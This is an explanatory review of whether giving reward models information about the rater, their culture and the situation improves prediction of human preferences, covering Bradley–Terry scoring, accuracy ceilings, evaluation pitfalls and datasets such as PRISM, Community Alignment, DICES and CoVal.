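# Conditioning reward models on who gave the feedback, their culture and the situation: datasets and measured gains

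## Context-free reward models and what counts as a gain

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's answer and returns a number meant to track how much people like that answer. Chatbot developers train one on human judgements, then use its scores in place of further judgements, because people could not read every answer a chatbot produces during training. Most reward models receive only the prompt and the answer, with no information about the rater (the person who judged the answers), the rater's culture, or what the rater was trying to do at the time. Researchers have started to record this kind of information and give it to the model, which is known as conditioning. Whether conditioning helps depends on the data and on what counts as a gain, and some of the arithmetic is counterintuitive.

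### From choices to scores

The raw material is a set of pairwise choices: a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. To turn choices into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give it in *LoRe*, which presents a method for personalising reward models, the probability that a rater prefers answer y1 to answer y2 for a prompt x is

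P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and the sigmoid converts the gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing because the result depends only on the gap, so a reward of 3.2 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

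Training works backwards from the choices. For each pair, write y+ for the answer the rater chose and y− for the other one. The loss on that pair is

−log sigmoid(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)),

which is small when the model puts the chosen answer well ahead and large when it puts it well behind. With a gap of 2 in the right direction the loss is about 0.13; with the same gap in the wrong direction it is about 2.13. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring down the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to finding the scoring function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

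Developers then use the scores in two main ways, both of which *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) mentions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. In best-of-N sampling, they have the chatbot write N answers to the same prompt and show the user the highest-scoring one, with no further training.

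The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons outside its training data in which it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Random guessing gets 50%. The natural baseline for a conditioned model is a pooled reward model, which receives only the prompt and answer and trains on all raters' judgements together. The gain is the conditioned model's pairwise accuracy minus the pooled model's, in percentage points.

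### What the formula leaves out

A reward model of the form r(x, y) is context-free. It gives each answer to a prompt a single score, regardless of who is reading or what they want the answer for. The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement between raters, but its usual interpretation treats that disagreement as scatter around a correct value. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes this interpretation, in which every answer has a fixed utility, each rater perceives that utility through their own bias, and those biases produce the randomness in the data. This does not account for people who want opposite things. If one user likes a formal answer and another likes a casual one, a shared scoring function tends towards giving both answers the same score, which serves neither user.

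Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most customers say in their feedback that they would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority then gets slightly better answers, but the students who needed the grant lose the advice that mattered to them.

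Siththaranjan and colleagues count as hidden context not only the rater's identity but also the day of the week on which the rater judged and the objective they were judging by. For example, one widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. These are different kinds of omission, and distinguishing them is useful because the context-free assumption combines two claims.

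One claim, shared scoring, is that people share a scoring function. Researchers test it by adding the rater or the rater's culture to the model's input and checking whether predictions improve. The other claim, stable scoring, is that a single person's scoring stays the same across situations (the topic, the purpose, the kind of conversation, the way of asking or the time). Testing it requires information about the situation, which information about the rater can't replace.

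Scoring can be shared across raters without being stable across situations, or stable without being shared. Suppose two raters each pick the short answer 90% of the time at work and 10% of the time at home, and divide their time evenly between the two. A reward model given only the rater's name learns that each rater picks the short answer half the time, so its accuracy stays at 50%. Given the setting instead, it reaches 90%. If one rater prefers short answers in both settings and the other prefers long ones, each 90% of the time, the name adds 40 points and the setting adds nothing. If one rater prefers short answers at work and long ones at home, and the other prefers the reverse, neither input helps alone, but together they raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. A null result from adding rater labels is therefore very weak evidence about whether scoring is stable across situations, and a null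 result from adding the situation is equally weak evidence about whether scoring is shared across raters.

The prompt already carries some of the context. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, an experiment on personalised chatbots, point out that preferences divide loosely by what people ask, so a model trained on pooled data can learn patterns that go with certain kinds of prompt. A context-free model can therefore take account of the topic, though not of the rater, which makes it a stronger baseline than its name suggests.

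### Why a real difference can leave accuracy unchanged

For a given prompt and pair of answers, let p be the share of raters who choose the first answer. A model with no information about the rater must pick the same answer for everyone. It is right with probability p if it picks the first and 1 − p if it picks the second, so its accuracy is at most max(p, 1 − p). The lowest possible error rate is therefore the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all cases. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses this standard result to work out how well any classifier could do on a given dataset.

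A model that is given the rater's group can predict a different answer for each group. Its best accuracy is the sum over groups of w_g · max(p_g, 1 − p_g), where w_g is group g's share of the raters and p_g is the share of that group choosing the first answer. This is never lower than the pooled figure, but it is often equal to it.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of one and 55% of the other choose the first of two answers. Overall, 62.5% choose it, so the context-free model predicts the first answer and is right 62.5% of the time. The conditioned model also predicts the first answer for each group and is right 70% and 55% of the time, which averages to 62.5%. Conditioning therefore gains nothing, even though the groups differ by 15 points. If only 40% of the second group chose the first answer, the context-free model would be right 55% of the time. The conditioned model would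 predict the second answer for that group and be right 60% of the time there, for an average of 65%.

| Group A choosing the first answer | Group B choosing the first answer | Best pooled accuracy | Best conditioned accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 95% | 55% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% | 10 |
| 55% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50 |

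Conditioning on a group improves accuracy only where the group's majority prefers a different answer from the pooled majority. A 10-point difference between groups can add five points of accuracy if their majorities prefer different answers, while a 40-point difference adds nothing if they prefer the same one. Where a group does prefer the other answer, the gain in average accuracy is the group's share of the raters times the margin of its preference. For example, a group that makes up a tenth of the raters and prefers the other answer by 60% to 40% on a fifth of the pairs adds 0.4 points to average accuracy. All of that gain goes to the group itself, whose accuracy on those pairs rises from 40% to 60%, so a tiny average gain can still matter a good deal to the few people it reaches.

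Pooled data cannot show which row of the table applies. If raters split 55 to 45 on a pair, they might all find it nearly a toss-up, or they might form two groups with strong, opposite preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this: when raters differ and the data contain only pairwise choices, no finite amount of data is enough to determine how preferences are distributed among them. Determining that requires recording who chose what or collecting rankings of three or more answers.

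The pooled bound applies to any predictor that lacks the rater's identity, but a Bradley–Terry model may fall short of it because it must use the same score for an answer in every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time, but B always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. B therefore has the higher Borda count, and the pooled model scores it above A. When raters compare A and B, the model is right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

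Accuracy also records only which answer came out ahead, so it can miss improvements in the predicted probabilities. For the groups at 70% and 55%, the pooled model's best estimate is 62.5% for everyone, which is wrong for both groups, while the conditioned model can report 70% and 55% correctly. Accuracy stays at 62.5%, but scoring rules that grade the probability itself show the improvement. The average Brier score, where lower is better, falls from 0.234 to 0.229, and the average log loss falls from 0.662 to 0.650. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that for two common scoring rules, based on the Brier score and the logarithm, the best policy is to report the true share of raters who prefer an answer (for the logarithmic rule, up to a cut-off near 0 and 1). Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the candidates, but reinforcement learning responds to the size of the reward gaps,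 so there the better probabilities could change what the chatbot learns.

### The ceiling

Conditioning cannot raise accuracy to 100% if raters disagree with themselves. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the room for personalisation as the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and raters' self-consistency, meaning how often they repeat their own judgement. A conditioned model can only gain accuracy within that gap. Researchers on recommender systems, who predict ratings for films and other items, had already described a similar limit, called the "magic barrier", when Jasberg and Sizov (2017) returned to it in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*.

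Few datasets include repeat judgments from the same rater, so direct measurements of rater consistency are scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like answers that draw on stored personal information, collected repeat judgments from ten raters. After three days, they judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

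The 68% retest agreement puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy somewhere between 68% and 80%, depending on how raters' inconsistency is spread across pairs. If a rater picks a given answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, they will agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts that answer will be right 80% of the time. If the rater is instead certain about some pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, the ceiling is 68%. This range doesn't allow for sampling error, which is ten points or more either way with 75 judgements from ten people.

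In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether raters have stable preferences to personalise to at all. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, for cases where one rater had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. This example shows inconsistent scores, but someone who uses a scale carelessly may still put two answers in the same order each time. It also involves a greeting, which gives raters little basis for a preference.

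Some of what looks like inconsistency in a rater's choices may be the situation changing. Suppose a rater picks the short answer on Mondays and the long one on Saturdays. A model given only the rater's name may do no better than chance on those choices, while a model also given the day can predict them perfectly. The accuracy ceiling therefore depends on the model's inputs, and adding the situation can raise it. Dong and colleagues note that simulated raters (language models or scoring functions that stand in for people) are perfectly consistent by construction. Their ceiling is therefore 100%, and gains measured on them may not carry over to people.

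### What a fair test needs

Most ways of getting a misleading gain involve comparing the conditioned model with the wrong baseline, most often an off-the-shelf reward model. The conditioned model has usually trained on judgements from the same dataset as the test, and the off-the-shelf model has not, so the difference between them mixes the benefit of training on that dataset with the benefit of knowing the rater. Comparing the conditioned model with a pooled model, trained on the same judgements but without information about the rater, avoids this problem.

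*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that splits each rater's scoring into a component shared by all raters and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, it was 3 points more accurate than the off-the-shelf model. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from the shared component. A comparison with the off-the-shelf model alone could have made that gain look like a benefit of personalisation.

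The same caution applies to methods that skip training and instead put a rater's past judgements into a language model's prompt. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of up to 9.9 points over a judge that receives no examples. Some of that improvement may come from seeing any worked examples of the task, rather than this rater's judgements in particular. Swapping in another rater's examples separates the two effects.

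Randomly reassigning context labels can test whether a gain comes from the context itself. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used this test on a related task, predicting which online comments a given rater would call toxic. They had 111,780 judgements from 5,002 raters, and they gave their model extra layers for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Extra layers add capacity, which might improve accuracy by itself and be mistaken for a benefit of knowing the rater's group. They therefore also trained a version with the raters shuffled among the groups at random, keeping the group sizes. For women, the F1 score (an accuracy measure, here out of 100) was 62.23 with no group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. No difference for any group was statistically significant.

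Even a gain that survives shuffling can come from the model recognising individual raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that demographic labels improved predictions mostly for raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education nobody else in the test set shared. For raters with a common combination, the improvement was minimal. The labels identified individuals, so the model had learned what each of those people tends to choose and nothing about people of that age or education. Testing on raters with no judgements in the training data rules out this explanation.

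A measured gain can also be noise. At an accuracy of around 65%, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either side with 1,000 test comparisons and nearly 1 point with 10,000. Running both models on the same comparisons and analysing the paired differences narrows the interval, but judgements from one rater resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of comparisons. Training adds noise too. Eldagla and colleagues found in their tuning runs that the random starting weights alone shifted accuracy by about 3 points, as much as their entire improvement over the off-the-shelf model, so they gave every configuration the same starting weights before comparing them.

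Bugs can affect measured accuracy more than all of this. When Eldagla and colleagues reran the code that Bose and colleagues had released with *LoRe*, they found that it formatted the chosen answer as ordinary text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could tell them apart by the brackets. With the formatting fixed, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf model. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had also affected the published accuracies.

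A null result also needs a control, because a method may miss differences that exist. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to the embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a reward model represents text) of PRISM's real answer pairs. They first removed any existing preference along one direction from the difference between each chosen and rejected answer, then added one that pointed one way for one group of raters and the opposite way for another. Accuracy rose from 54% with no added signal to about 83% with one of moderate strength, so the method can detect personal preferences of that kind in that amount of data. It could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings don't capture.

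## Preference datasets that record the rater and the setting

To test whether people share a scoring function, researchers need to know who made each judgement, but one of the most widely used preference datasets omits this information. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the dataset. Paid workers chatted with a language model that offered two answers at every turn. For the helpfulness half of the data, they picked the more helpful answer. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The workers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Most of the data came from US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

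*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) counts 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters in this dataset, which doesn't label who made each choice. The true number of raters is probably higher, because 115 matches the number of general workers in Bai and colleagues' demographic survey, which also lists 28 "select" workers whom they kept on throughout the project. But the data may reflect fewer people than either number suggests, because about 20 people had produced some 80% of it when Bai and colleagues chose their select workers.

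Without rater labels, nobody can hold out raters for testing, shuffle the labels as a control, or distinguish a disagreement between two people from one person's inconsistency. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time on a sample of roughly 320 comparisons, and nobody can tell from the data how much of that gap comes from taste and how much from carelessness. Bai and colleagues also dropped comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. This removed many near-ties, on which raters tend to be least consistent.

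The dataset does record one piece of context, whether the worker was judging helpfulness or harm. This matters because reward models trained mainly on one type of judgment did much worse than chance on the other.

In 2026 He and colleagues filled part of the gap by having 32 trained raters judge some of the same conversations again and recording who made each judgement. Each half of the data had 21 raters, who each made 100 judgements on a pool of 700 conversations. This gave three raters per conversation, which is enough to compare individuals but far too few to compare groups.

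### Linking ratings to people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to supply missing information about raters. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each person first filled in a survey about their use of chatbots and their background, including age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country. They also described their values in a few sentences and rated how important it was for a chatbot to be factual, creative, safe and so on.

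The survey also asked each person to write a "constitution", a short statement of how an AI system should and shouldn't behave. The instructions invited people to say whether the AI should act differently in different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling. Some statements may therefore contain information about situations as well as the person.

In the importance ratings, people mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a chatbot needs to be aligned with their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for their choices in actual conversations. A reward model given the survey answers may therefore learn less about a rater than the survey's length suggests.

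Kirk and colleagues then asked each person to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. In an unguided conversation, people could talk about anything. In a values-guided one, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In a controversy-guided one, they chose a subject that people in their community or country would disagree about.

In each PRISM conversation, the rater wrote an opening prompt, and up to four of 21 chatbots answered it. The rater scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never showed it, so that raters would not anchor on their earlier scores. The chatbot with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated answers.

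Unlike a choice, a score for every answer shows the size of each preference and lets researchers train on every pair of answers, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out. Four scores from an opening turn give six pairs, and two scores from a later turn give one, so PRISM could yield up to about 67,000 pairs, about 48,000 of them from opening turns. The six pairs from an opening turn all depend on the same four scores, so they are not independent, and one careless score affects three of them. Pairs from later turns are weak in a different way because both answers come from the same chatbot, which makes the answers more alike and their scores closer together.

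Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, because people often favour longer answers and because reading tires them. This makes comparisons cleaner but removes much of the variation in length, depth and layout, so PRISM contains little evidence of which people prefer thorough answers and which prefer brief ones. Gains measured on PRISM could therefore understate what conditioning would achieve with answers of ordinary length.

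Letting raters write their own prompts has a similar trade-off. The prompts are about things the raters cared to ask, but two raters may score differently because of their tastes, the questions they asked or the chatbots they happened to get. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and checked whether a rater's background predicted the topic. With the conversation type held fixed, 11% of the estimated links between background and topic were significant at the 1% level, more than chance would produce. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel. The conversation type also strongly affected the topic, as intended.

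Every rater in PRISM was meant to hold conversations of all three types, so the dataset is one of the few that could show whether the same person scores differently in different situations. But two conversations of each type are very little to learn a person's tastes from, let alone how those tastes shift. Zhang and colleagues count 6 conversations and 19 comparisons for the median rater, where a comparison is one turn in which the rater judged a set of answers.

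The sample also skews Western. Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people each in the UK and the US to match those countries' populations on age, gender and ethnicity, so these two countries supply roughly 40% of the raters. They balanced the rest across world regions, with far fewer people per country. The sample is disproportionately white and educated, and nearly all the conversations are in English. PRISM is therefore weak evidence about the preferences of someone who lives in Kenya or Indonesia and uses a chatbot in another language. The chatbots date from 2023, although Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the raters two years later for *PRISM-X* and linked their new judgements to their old profiles.

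### Putting the same answers before many raters

Each prompt in PRISM has only one rater, so researchers cannot directly measure what share of people prefer one answer to another. The possible gain from conditioning depends on that share. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked. But chatbots answered each person separately, so they were generally not scoring the same text.

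Community Alignment, a dataset released by Zhang and colleagues at Meta, reuses some prompts together with their answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose the best of four candidate answers, most of them written by one model to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues wrote some of the opening prompts, and the raters wrote the rest and all later prompts. Conversations ran for two to four turns.

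The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, three to four times as many as in PRISM, which makes the dataset better suited to learning individual tastes. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One liked an answer for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. These explanations can show whether a rater chose an answer for its content or its presentation. PRISM also has written feedback, but it covers a whole conversation, so it is harder to tie to a particular choice.

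At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts with the same candidate answers. These shared prompts account for at least 11% of all comparisons, and they overlap only at the opening turn because raters wrote the later prompts themselves. Ten raters are too few to estimate preferences precisely on a single prompt. If they split evenly between two answers, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 30 points either way. Averaged over thousands of prompts, though, the data can give a good estimate of how often raters disagree.

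Raters in Community Alignment choose one answer out of four. Each choice gives three training pairs, because the rater preferred the winner to each of the other answers, but it doesn't show how the rater would rank those three. The dataset therefore yields up to about 700,000 pairs, each with less information about strength of preference than a pair from PRISM. It also records little about the situation. It includes the prompt, the language and the turn, but has nothing like PRISM's three conversation types.

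The raters came from a data-labelling company and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Zhang and colleagues trained them, tested their attention and had people audit their written explanations. These steps should reduce noise, but they may also make the raters less like ordinary users, who have no instructions and no reason to read four answers closely. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The full set of 3,603 is not balanced this way, so its average does not represent the five national populations.

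For more raters per item, the best source is DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, built to study disagreement about safety. They started from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and asked raters to judge its last reply. DICES consists of two sets:

- DICES-990 has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the US and India. Each rater judged some of the conversations, and each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings.
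- DICES-350 has 350 conversations and 123 US raters, all of whom judged every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues recruited for equal numbers across combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups, then removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104.

Raters answered 16 or 24 questions per conversation about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall rating of the conversation was unsafe. In DICES-350, just over 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Much of the material is milder than its origin suggests, and in-house experts classed more than 40% of the conversations as benign. An example in *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the larger set, ends with the chatbot telling someone they don't have to talk to it.

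A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation in DICES-350, and five others checked the label. The expert label and the raters' majority vote differed on 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. A model trained on expert labels would be stricter than most of these raters, and conditioning on demographics would not fix that.

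With DICES, researchers can compute the share of each group that calls a conversation unsafe and count the conversations on which a group's majority differs from the overall majority. Conditioning on the group can improve accuracy only on those conversations. In DICES-350, the margin of error near an even split is about 10 percentage points for all 104 raters together, but 20 to 27 points for the ethnic groups, which have between 13 and 25 members each. If a group's majority appears to differ from the overall majority on one conversation, the difference could easily be chance.

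DICES has only 1,340 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error. The dataset also records safety judgements of single replies, whereas a reward model has to rank answers. Two raters who agree that both answers are safe may still prefer different ones, so results on DICES don't transfer directly to everyday preferences.

MultiPref, a preference dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four judgements for each comparison: two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The raters come from a pool of 227 people. About 26% of the judgements are ties once the longest answers are removed. Pairwise training usually discards ties, so a model trained that way never learns where raters see no difference.

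### How filtering makes a benchmark harder

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) searched existing data for pairs on which personalisation might matter. Their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, draws on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The Arena data identify users but include no information about their background. Ryan and colleagues first dropped PRISM pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%, then applied three filters to both sources.

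| Step | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Keep users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Keep prompts and answers open to personal taste | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Keep pairs on which LLM judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The starting figure for PRISM is its number of rated answers, though the number of pairs is similar. The starting count is 1,396 users, so about a hundred of the 1,500 people probably filled in the survey but never rated a conversation.

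The first filter is needed because a method must have some of a user's choices to learn from and others to be tested on. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove pairs where reasonable people would not disagree about which answer was better, such as answers to a request to sort a list of numbers. Its labels matched Ryan and colleagues' on 83% of a small hand-labelled sample, so the filter kept some unsuitable pairs and removed some suitable ones.

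The third filter lowers scores the most. Five LLM judges (language models prompted to say which answer is better) assessed each pair with the answers in both orders. Ryan and colleagues removed the pair if all five agreed, reasoning that it was either too obvious or the result of a mistaken or mischievous choice. This removed 66% of the remaining Arena pairs and 37% of those in PRISM.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose five judges make independent errors, and each picks the rater's answer 95% of the time on half of the pairs (the easy ones) and 50% of the time on the other half (the toss-ups). Each judge is then right on 72.5% of all pairs. All five agree on about 77% of the easy pairs but only 6% of the toss-ups, so the filter removes mostly easy pairs. On the remaining pairs, the same judge is right only about 55% of the time, although its ability hasn't changed.

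Llama 3.3 70B, prompted as a judge with no information about the user, was right on 54% of the PRISM pairs and 57% of the Arena pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored 56% and 60%. Both models were among the five judges used to filter out easy pairs, which partly explains their low scores. Pooled reward models, which Ryan and colleagues trained on the unfiltered data, did better, scoring 62% to 64% on PRISM and 68% to 71% on Arena. They were also tested without the easy pairs, so none of these figures measures how well a reward model predicts preferences in ordinary use.

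The filters distort gains as well as scores. The second and third filters together keep 32% of the PRISM pairs from users with enough data, and 13% of the Arena pairs. If conditioning adds four points on the benchmark and changes nothing on the discarded pairs, it adds about 1.3 points across all of those users' PRISM pairs and about half a point across their Arena pairs. A four-point benchmark gain could therefore reflect a change that few users would notice.

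The filter may also remove pairs on which conditioning would help. LLM judges may disagree because two answers are equally good, in which case the rater's choice is close to random. They may also all agree on a question that divides people. One of the removed prompts asked for films like the video game Factorio, which is surely a matter of taste. A rater with unusual preferences will sometimes choose against all five judges, and the filter treats that choice as a mistake. Judgements from several people on the same pair would better show where tastes differ, but neither PRISM nor Chatbot Arena has them.

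The median user has 7 pairs left in the Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part. Only the last 30% of each user's pairs are used for testing, which is about two pairs for a typical Arena user. The 95% confidence intervals on the Arena results are four to six points either side, wider than many of the differences between methods.

### Sets released in 2026

Several newer datasets record information that PRISM and Community Alignment don't. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to invented prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They then rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10 and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, with about 17 raters each. The team works at OpenAI, which says each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and explained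 their rankings. *Public input on model behavior*, the description OpenAI published with the data, lists a separate file on the raters.

A full ranking of four answers shows how a rater orders the ones they didn't choose, which Community Alignment can't show. The criteria also record why people disagree. On the basic-income question, some people wanted an answer that presented both sides and others wanted one that took a clear position. A reward model could in principle learn which kind of person it was predicting for.

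Hitzig and colleagues also turned the averaged criteria into a context-free rule that gives each answer a single score. They tested it on new answers to 140 of the prompts. The score agreed with the raters' average ranking on about 75% of pairs but with individual raters' choices on only a little over 60%. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between people, so close agreement with the average ranking is weak evidence that a model serves any one of them well. In this test, 685 of the original raters returned to prompts they had already seen, but they ranked one of the old answers against two rewrites, so the data don't show whether they would have repeated their earlier choices.

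The dataset in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes planned repeats, which gave the 68% retest agreement, but it has only 821 judgements from 87 people. The paper tests reward models only on pairs where the rater called one response much better than the other. This restriction gives a cleaner target but, like Anthropic's exclusion of weak preferences, makes prediction look easier than it would be on all pairs.

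*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) adds about 23,000 judgements, with ten raters per scenario, and records the raters' demographics. Raters chose between two courses of action, so the data concern conduct more than the quality of AI answers. On average, demographic groups were similarly inclined towards actions that showed a given trait, but groups with similar averages may still disagree about which actions to support.

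Two other releases have wider coverage. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) presents HUMAINE, which uses demographically representative samples to compare chatbots. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic preference data from a values survey in 92 countries, so the preferences come from survey answers rather than from people reading AI answers.

### Which questions each set can answer

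Testing shared scoring works best when many raters judge the same answers, as in Community Alignment, DICES and CoVal. Testing stable scoring requires the same raters in several situations, which PRISM offers on a small scale. Estimating the ceiling takes repeat judgements. None of these datasets has many raters judging the same answers in more than one situation and then judging some of them again, so researchers have to combine results from datasets with different people, prompts and ways of collecting judgements.

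| Dataset | Rater identity | Country and background | Situation | Repeat judgements | Shared prompts | Question it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Not released | Not linked to choices | Helpfulness or harm | None | No | Does scoring change with the purpose of the judgement? |
| PRISM | Yes | Detailed survey and written statements | Three conversation types | A few, by accident | No | Do a rater's profile, past choices or kind of conversation improve prediction? |
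| Community Alignment | Yes | Five countries, with age, gender and ethnicity | Prompt, language and turn only | None reported | 2,582 with ten or more raters | Do people and countries differ over the same answers, and can a model learn individual tastes? |
| DICES | Yes | US and India, with age and gender; ethnicity in the US set | Topic and degree of harm for some conversations | None reported | All, with about 60 to 104 raters | Do groups differ over what is unsafe? |
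| PersonalRewardBench | Yes | PRISM part only | As in its sources | None added | No | Which personalisation method does best on difficult pairs? |
| CoVal | Yes | 19 countries | Contested prompts only | Same prompts, new answers | About 17 raters per prompt | Which criteria lie behind disagreement? |

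## Surveys of how far preferences differ between groups

Giving a reward model someone's age or country can only help if people of different ages or countries have different preferences. Researchers can check this with a survey before training a reward model. Of the two largest surveys, one compares people by age, ethnicity and politics within the US and UK, and the other compares people in five countries.

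### HUMAINE: age, ethnicity and politics

Prolific, which recruited PRISM's raters for Kirk and colleagues, also runs the HUMAINE ranking of chatbots. Its researchers wrote *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which covers 23,404 people and 28 chatbots. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the choice of participants matters. It has released the data, so others can check the results.

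Prolific recruited from 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus supporters of five parties in the UK and Democrats, Republicans and independents in the US. Each participant picked a topic and sent at least three messages. Two unnamed chatbots answered each message side by side, and the participant chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific criteria, such as communication style. The 119,890 judgements count each criterion separately, so they represent about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per person. The data are sufficient to compare groups but reveal almost nothing about any individual's tastes.

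Everyone in HUMAINE belongs to several groups at once. If a young Democrat prefers one chatbot, the reason could be age, politics or neither. To separate these effects, Prolific used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that scores whole chatbots instead of single answers. For each criterion, chatbot i has a baseline skill θ_i, plus a shift for each age band, ethnic group and political group. Let d_i be the sum of the three shifts that apply to a particular rater. Chatbot i's advantage over chatbot j for that rater is

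η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (d_i − d_j)/√3.

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three attributes on the same scale as the effect of one. The probabilities of i winning, a tie and j winning are proportional to e^η, ν and e^(−η), where ν sets how common ties are on that criterion. For two equally good chatbots, a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. When the rater picks a winner, i wins with probability sigmoid(2η), so a group shift that adds 0.1 to η in an even match raises this probability from 50% to 55%.

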